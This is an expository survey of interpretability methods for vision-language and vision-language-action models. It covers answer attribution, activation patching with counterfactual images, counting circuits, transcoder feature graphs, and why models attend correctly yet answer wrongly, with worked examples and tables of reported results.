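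## Tracing a written answer back to the image, from 2023

A vision-language model's written answer has no single score to explain. The model chooses each word using the image $I$, the question $q$ and the words it has already written, so the probability of an answer $y$ is a product:

$$p(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the words before word $t$. An explanation can account for one word, a phrase or the whole answer, and the map can differ for each. Some words barely depend on the image, because grammar or the earlier words already make them likely.

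### One caption, several targets

Suppose a model captions a photograph "A dog catches a frisbee". To find out which region mattered, one could hide the dog or the frisbee, keep the caption fixed and measure the factor by which its probability falls:

| Target | Dog hidden | Frisbee hidden |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 8 | 1 |
| "catches" | 1.25 | 2 |
| "frisbee" | 1.2 | 2 |
| "catches a frisbee" | 1.5 | 4 |
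| The whole caption | 12 | 4 |

The factors for the words multiply, and both instances of "a" have a factor of 1. The frisbee matters more than the dog for the phrase, but less for the whole caption. Hiding the frisbee only halves the probability of the word "frisbee", because "A dog catches a" already makes that word likely.

The table also understates the dog's effect on later words. If the model wrote a new caption with the dog hidden, it might begin with "A man" and never mention a frisbee.

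### Following evidence through written reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an image patch can affect the answer through many intermediate words. In one example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the important evidence was an officer's cap. The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence on the answer, 51st by influence along the strongest route through the reasoning, and 2nd by total influence along all routes.

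VTRACE starts by estimating how much each token directly influences every later token. Attention adds a vector to the later token, and each earlier token supplies part of that vector. From each part, VTRACE subtracts the average for tokens of the same kind (image or text), then measures how far the remainder points in the same direction as the whole vector. It discards negative values and averages over layers.

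The rescaled results form a matrix $\hat W$, and the next stage adds up routes of every length:

$$R = \gamma \hat W + \gamma^2 \hat W^2 + \dots = (\mathbf I - \gamma \hat W)^{-1} - \mathbf I$$

The setting $\gamma$ controls how much weight longer routes get. Suppose the cap has a direct influence of 0.1 on the answer and 0.5 on the word "badge", which has an influence of 0.4 on the answer. With $\gamma = 1$, the cap's total influence is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

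Punctuation and the letters of answer options can outrank relevant patches, so the last stage of VTRACE makes image and text scores comparable. It measures how far the log-probability of the response falls after removing the image, the prompt text or both. If the drops are 2, 5 and 6 respectively, the image's Shapley value is (2 + 6 − 5)/2 = 1.5 and the text's is 4.5, so image tokens receive a quarter of the total.

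Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven older methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, using Qwen3-VL-8B. The insertion and deletion tests tracked the average probability of the words in the model's original response. The table shows the best older method for each score.

| Tokens ranked | Model's answer | Insertion, best older method | Insertion, VTRACE | Deletion, best older method | Deletion, VTRACE |
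|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Correct | 0.590 | 0.644 | 0.377 | 0.333 |
| Image | Incorrect | 0.603 | 0.636 | 0.424 | 0.398 |
| Image and text | Correct | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.209 | 0.171 |
| Image and text | Incorrect | 0.605 | 0.640 | 0.200 | 0.176 |

VTRACE did better in every comparison (higher insertion and lower deletion), though its lead was smaller when the answer was incorrect. For an incorrect answer, a good score means the map highlights what supported the mistake. Without indirect routes, the insertion score over all answers fell from 0.631 to 0.578 for image tokens and from 0.610 to 0.470 for image and text together.

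These tests keep the original response in place, as in the caption example. After the cap is gone, the model can still read the word "badge" in its own reasoning. The scores therefore cannot show whether removing the cap would have led the model to reason differently.

### Two pictures that differ in one fact

Activation patching can test what a model's internal activity does, but it needs two inputs that lead to different answers. Researchers can swap a single word in a text, but changing a single fact in a photograph is harder, so the earliest work used noise.

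Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied BLIP, a model that answers questions about images. They asked it about colours in COCO photographs, disrupted the image vectors with random noise, then restored the original activity of one token at one layer. They measured recovery as

$$\Gamma = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

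where each $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. If it is 0.8 for the clean image, 0.2 with noise and 0.5 after patching, the recovery is 0.5. Over 200 questions, restoring activity helped mainly in the last of the 12 layers that process the question and the last three that produce the answer. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP may not use the image until then, or that the final layers may override weaker effects from earlier ones.

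The noise may also have distorted the result. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues replaced it with pairs of photographs, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. In both BLIP and LLaVA, these pairs showed effects in earlier and middle feed-forward layers, whereas noise highlighted only the last layer. The model received ordinary images in both runs, although the photographs in a pair could still differ in background.

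In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) controlled the background too, by repainting only the region that showed a chosen object, attribute or relation. They inspected the results and discarded the roughly 10% in which the edit had failed or changed something else. They also kept only pairs in which the model answered correctly for the original image and differently for the edited one. This ensures there is an effect to trace, but it excludes edits that don't change the model's answer.

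*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) automates the inspection by requiring enough change inside the intended region and little outside it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) avoids the problem by using the same image in both runs and changing the prompt. Its aim is to find out what makes a model that is shown a blue strawberry answer "blue" or the usual "red".

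### Two routes from image to answer

Information from the image can reach the last prompt token, where the model starts its answer, in two ways. That token can attend directly to the image tokens, or it can attend to question tokens that have already collected the information. Earlier studies that blocked attention between tokens had reached conflicting conclusions about which route models use.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested this by asking Qwen3-VL-4B the same question about two images with different answers. They copied the question tokens' activity from one run into the other at every layer, so the image tokens supported one answer and the question tokens supported the other. For questions about left and right in photographs, the second image was the first one mirrored. The table shows how often the model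 gave the answer supported by the question tokens.

| Task | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Relating two objects | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Locating an object in the image | 0% | 89.9% |

The route therefore depends on the task and sometimes on the type of image. It also depends on the wording of the prompt. Listing the possible answers made the model rely more on question tokens when naming objects.

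When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route, the model could often still answer correctly by using the question tokens. Ablation can therefore miss a route, just as it can miss a GAN unit that has backups.

### How a model counts dots

Simple synthetic images allow a closer match between the two pictures. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs of images that differed in the number of black dots but otherwise had the same layout. They patched one group of tokens at a time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layer by layer, and recorded how often the model's answer switched to the other image's number.

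Before layer 15, patching the image tokens usually switched the answer, as expected, since replacing all of them early on is much like swapping the picture. Between layers 15 and 22, their influence fell while the last prompt token's influence rose, peaking at layer 23. The question tokens had almost no effect, so counting dots seems to use the direct route.

The team then patched single attention heads and found that 43 of 784 had a clear effect on the answer. They labelled heads by where they attended and which words their output most resembled:

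- Heads in layer 1 mostly represented colour and shape.
- Heads in layers 18 to 24 attended to the objects and produced number words.
- Later heads paid little attention to the image and gathered number information from the text tokens.

Based on these findings, they fine-tuned the model on 8,000 images of dots and polygons. They also trained selected layers to attend to the objects and sharpened the attention of the important counting heads. The table shows percent accuracy on realistic generated images, on the PixMo-Count counting benchmark, and averaged over three general benchmarks.

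| Version | Generated images | PixMo-Count | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.5 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.8 | 61.7 | 59.1 |
| With attention training | 82.3 | 63.3 | 59.5 |
| With sharpened heads as well | 84.8 | 64.2 | 59.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which requires no knowledge of the circuit, produced more than half of the average improvement in counting. Che and colleagues suggest that the general benchmarks improved because counting shares over a third of its most important heads with reasoning tasks. The overlap fits this explanation, but ordinary fine-tuning also accounts for most of the gain on those benchmarks.

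### Circuits made of features

An attention head can carry several kinds of information, so Yang, Xiong and colleagues traced links between individual features in Gemma-3-4B (*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, 2026). For each of the 34 layers, they trained a transcoder, a sparse stand-in for the layer's feed-forward network. They then calculated how the active features contributed to one another and to the answer, and grouped similar features by hand.

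In one experiment, the model completed the phrase "This is the planet" for a picture of Mars. The team suppressed features for the appearance of Mars and activated features taken from the same task with a picture of Earth. This changed later features and the final answer to ones related to Earth. The Mars picture had also activated features for space shuttles, although no shuttle appeared in the picture or the prompt.

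When given a picture of the sum "1 + 2", the model activated visual features for the numeral "3" in its intermediate layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does part of the arithmetic in visual form, but they acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that only represent its result.

Another graph was about a hand with six fingers, which the model described as having five. Features for hands strongly supported "five" and outweighed the features for six. If this explanation is right, suppressing the hand features should make the model answer "six" more often.

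The evidence consists of examples that people inspected, without success rates or effect sizes. The interventions also used a version of the model with transcoders in place of its feed-forward networks, so the original model might respond differently. Wider tests would be slow, because one graph takes about 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, and finding out what its roughly 1,000 features respond to takes another 20 hours.

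### Looking in the right place and answering wrongly

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, tested whether models that answer wrongly have missed the relevant part of the image. They used questions for which people had marked the region containing the answer. In the deeper layers, models attended more to that region than to the rest of the image, even when they answered wrongly.

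The team then darkened the areas that received little attention and asked the questions again. Across eight models, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points. A small LLaVA model gained the most, at 11.1 points, but the team used a Qwen model's attention to darken the images for the LLaVA and InternVL models. The four models that used their own attention still improved by about 5.5 points.

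An attention map that covers the right region does not prove that the model read it correctly. Most of these questions involved text in documents or scenes, and a model could attend to a number and still misread a digit. Darkening the background may also help simply by removing distractions.

Evidence about what the internal activity contains is therefore more informative. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on images of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. A simple classifier could read the colour in the image from an early layer about equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". Larger models followed the image more often. For Qwen2-VL, the colour in the image had the higher final score in 75% of cases with 7 billion parameters and 96% with 72 billion.

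Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also copied the activity of all tokens from a run with a normal banana into a run with the blue one. This switched 60 to 84% of answers from the colour shown to the usual colour, whereas patching only the last token switched at most 1%. Nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens. This shows that the image tokens still control the answer at the patched layer, but it doesn't explain why a model sometimes answers "yellow" when its image tokens represent blue.

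Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, examined how training affects this gap. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, on two grid puzzles, a card game and a navigation task. They also asked it questions about images from these tasks, such as how many holes a map contained.

Before training, the model answered 28.9% of the hole questions correctly, but a classifier trained on a middle layer's activity gave the right number for 80.6% of the images. That layer therefore held most of the information, though perhaps not in a form the model could use. As the model trained, the classifier's accuracy on that layer rose to 91.7%, while accuracy on the vision encoder's output stayed between 65.6% and 68.9%.

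Attention to the image rose only slightly. At the start, an image token received 0.340 times the average attention per token, and by the end 0.358 times. To test whether attention matters, the team raised the attention to image tokens in the deeper half of the untrained model:

| Task | Unchanged | More attention to the image |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (counting holes) | 28.9% | 33.9% |
| EzPoints (reading cards) | 82.2% | 83.3% |
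| Sokoban (counting boxes) | 25.0% | 27.9% |
| Navigation (recognising objects) | 78.8% | 80.5% |

This shows that attention can limit accuracy, but the gains were modest, whereas reinforcement learning improved accuracy by up to about 11 points. In a variant that learned how much attention to add, relative attention to the image in Sokoban rose from 0.411 to 0.632. Attention shifted far less during reinforcement learning, so that shift may explain little of the improvement in accuracy.

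### Whether robots use their instructions

The same methods apply to vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested two of them, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on 10,000 moments from recordings of ten tasks. They kept the images the same and changed the instruction in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction, naming an object that was not there, and deleting the instruction.

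Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, but only weakly to absent objects. GR00T N1.7 reacted to an absent object about as much as to a synonym, although the task had become impossible. The models had been fine-tuned on this set of tasks, so the scene alone may have indicated what to do.

The target was the error between the predicted movement and the recorded one. A strong reaction when "right" replaced "left" therefore shows that the word influenced the movement, but not that the robot would have gone right.

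To save computation, Wulff and Cangelosi mostly used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching from gradients:

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{changed}})^\top \nabla_{a_{\text{changed}}} M$$

Here $a$ is a layer's activity with the original or changed instruction, and $M$ is the target. In selected layers checked with actual patching, the estimates correlated with the measured effects at 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5. In several layers of π0.5, the estimated effect of reversing a direction was close to zero, while actual patching had a large effect. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to which layers of π0.5 process the instruction.
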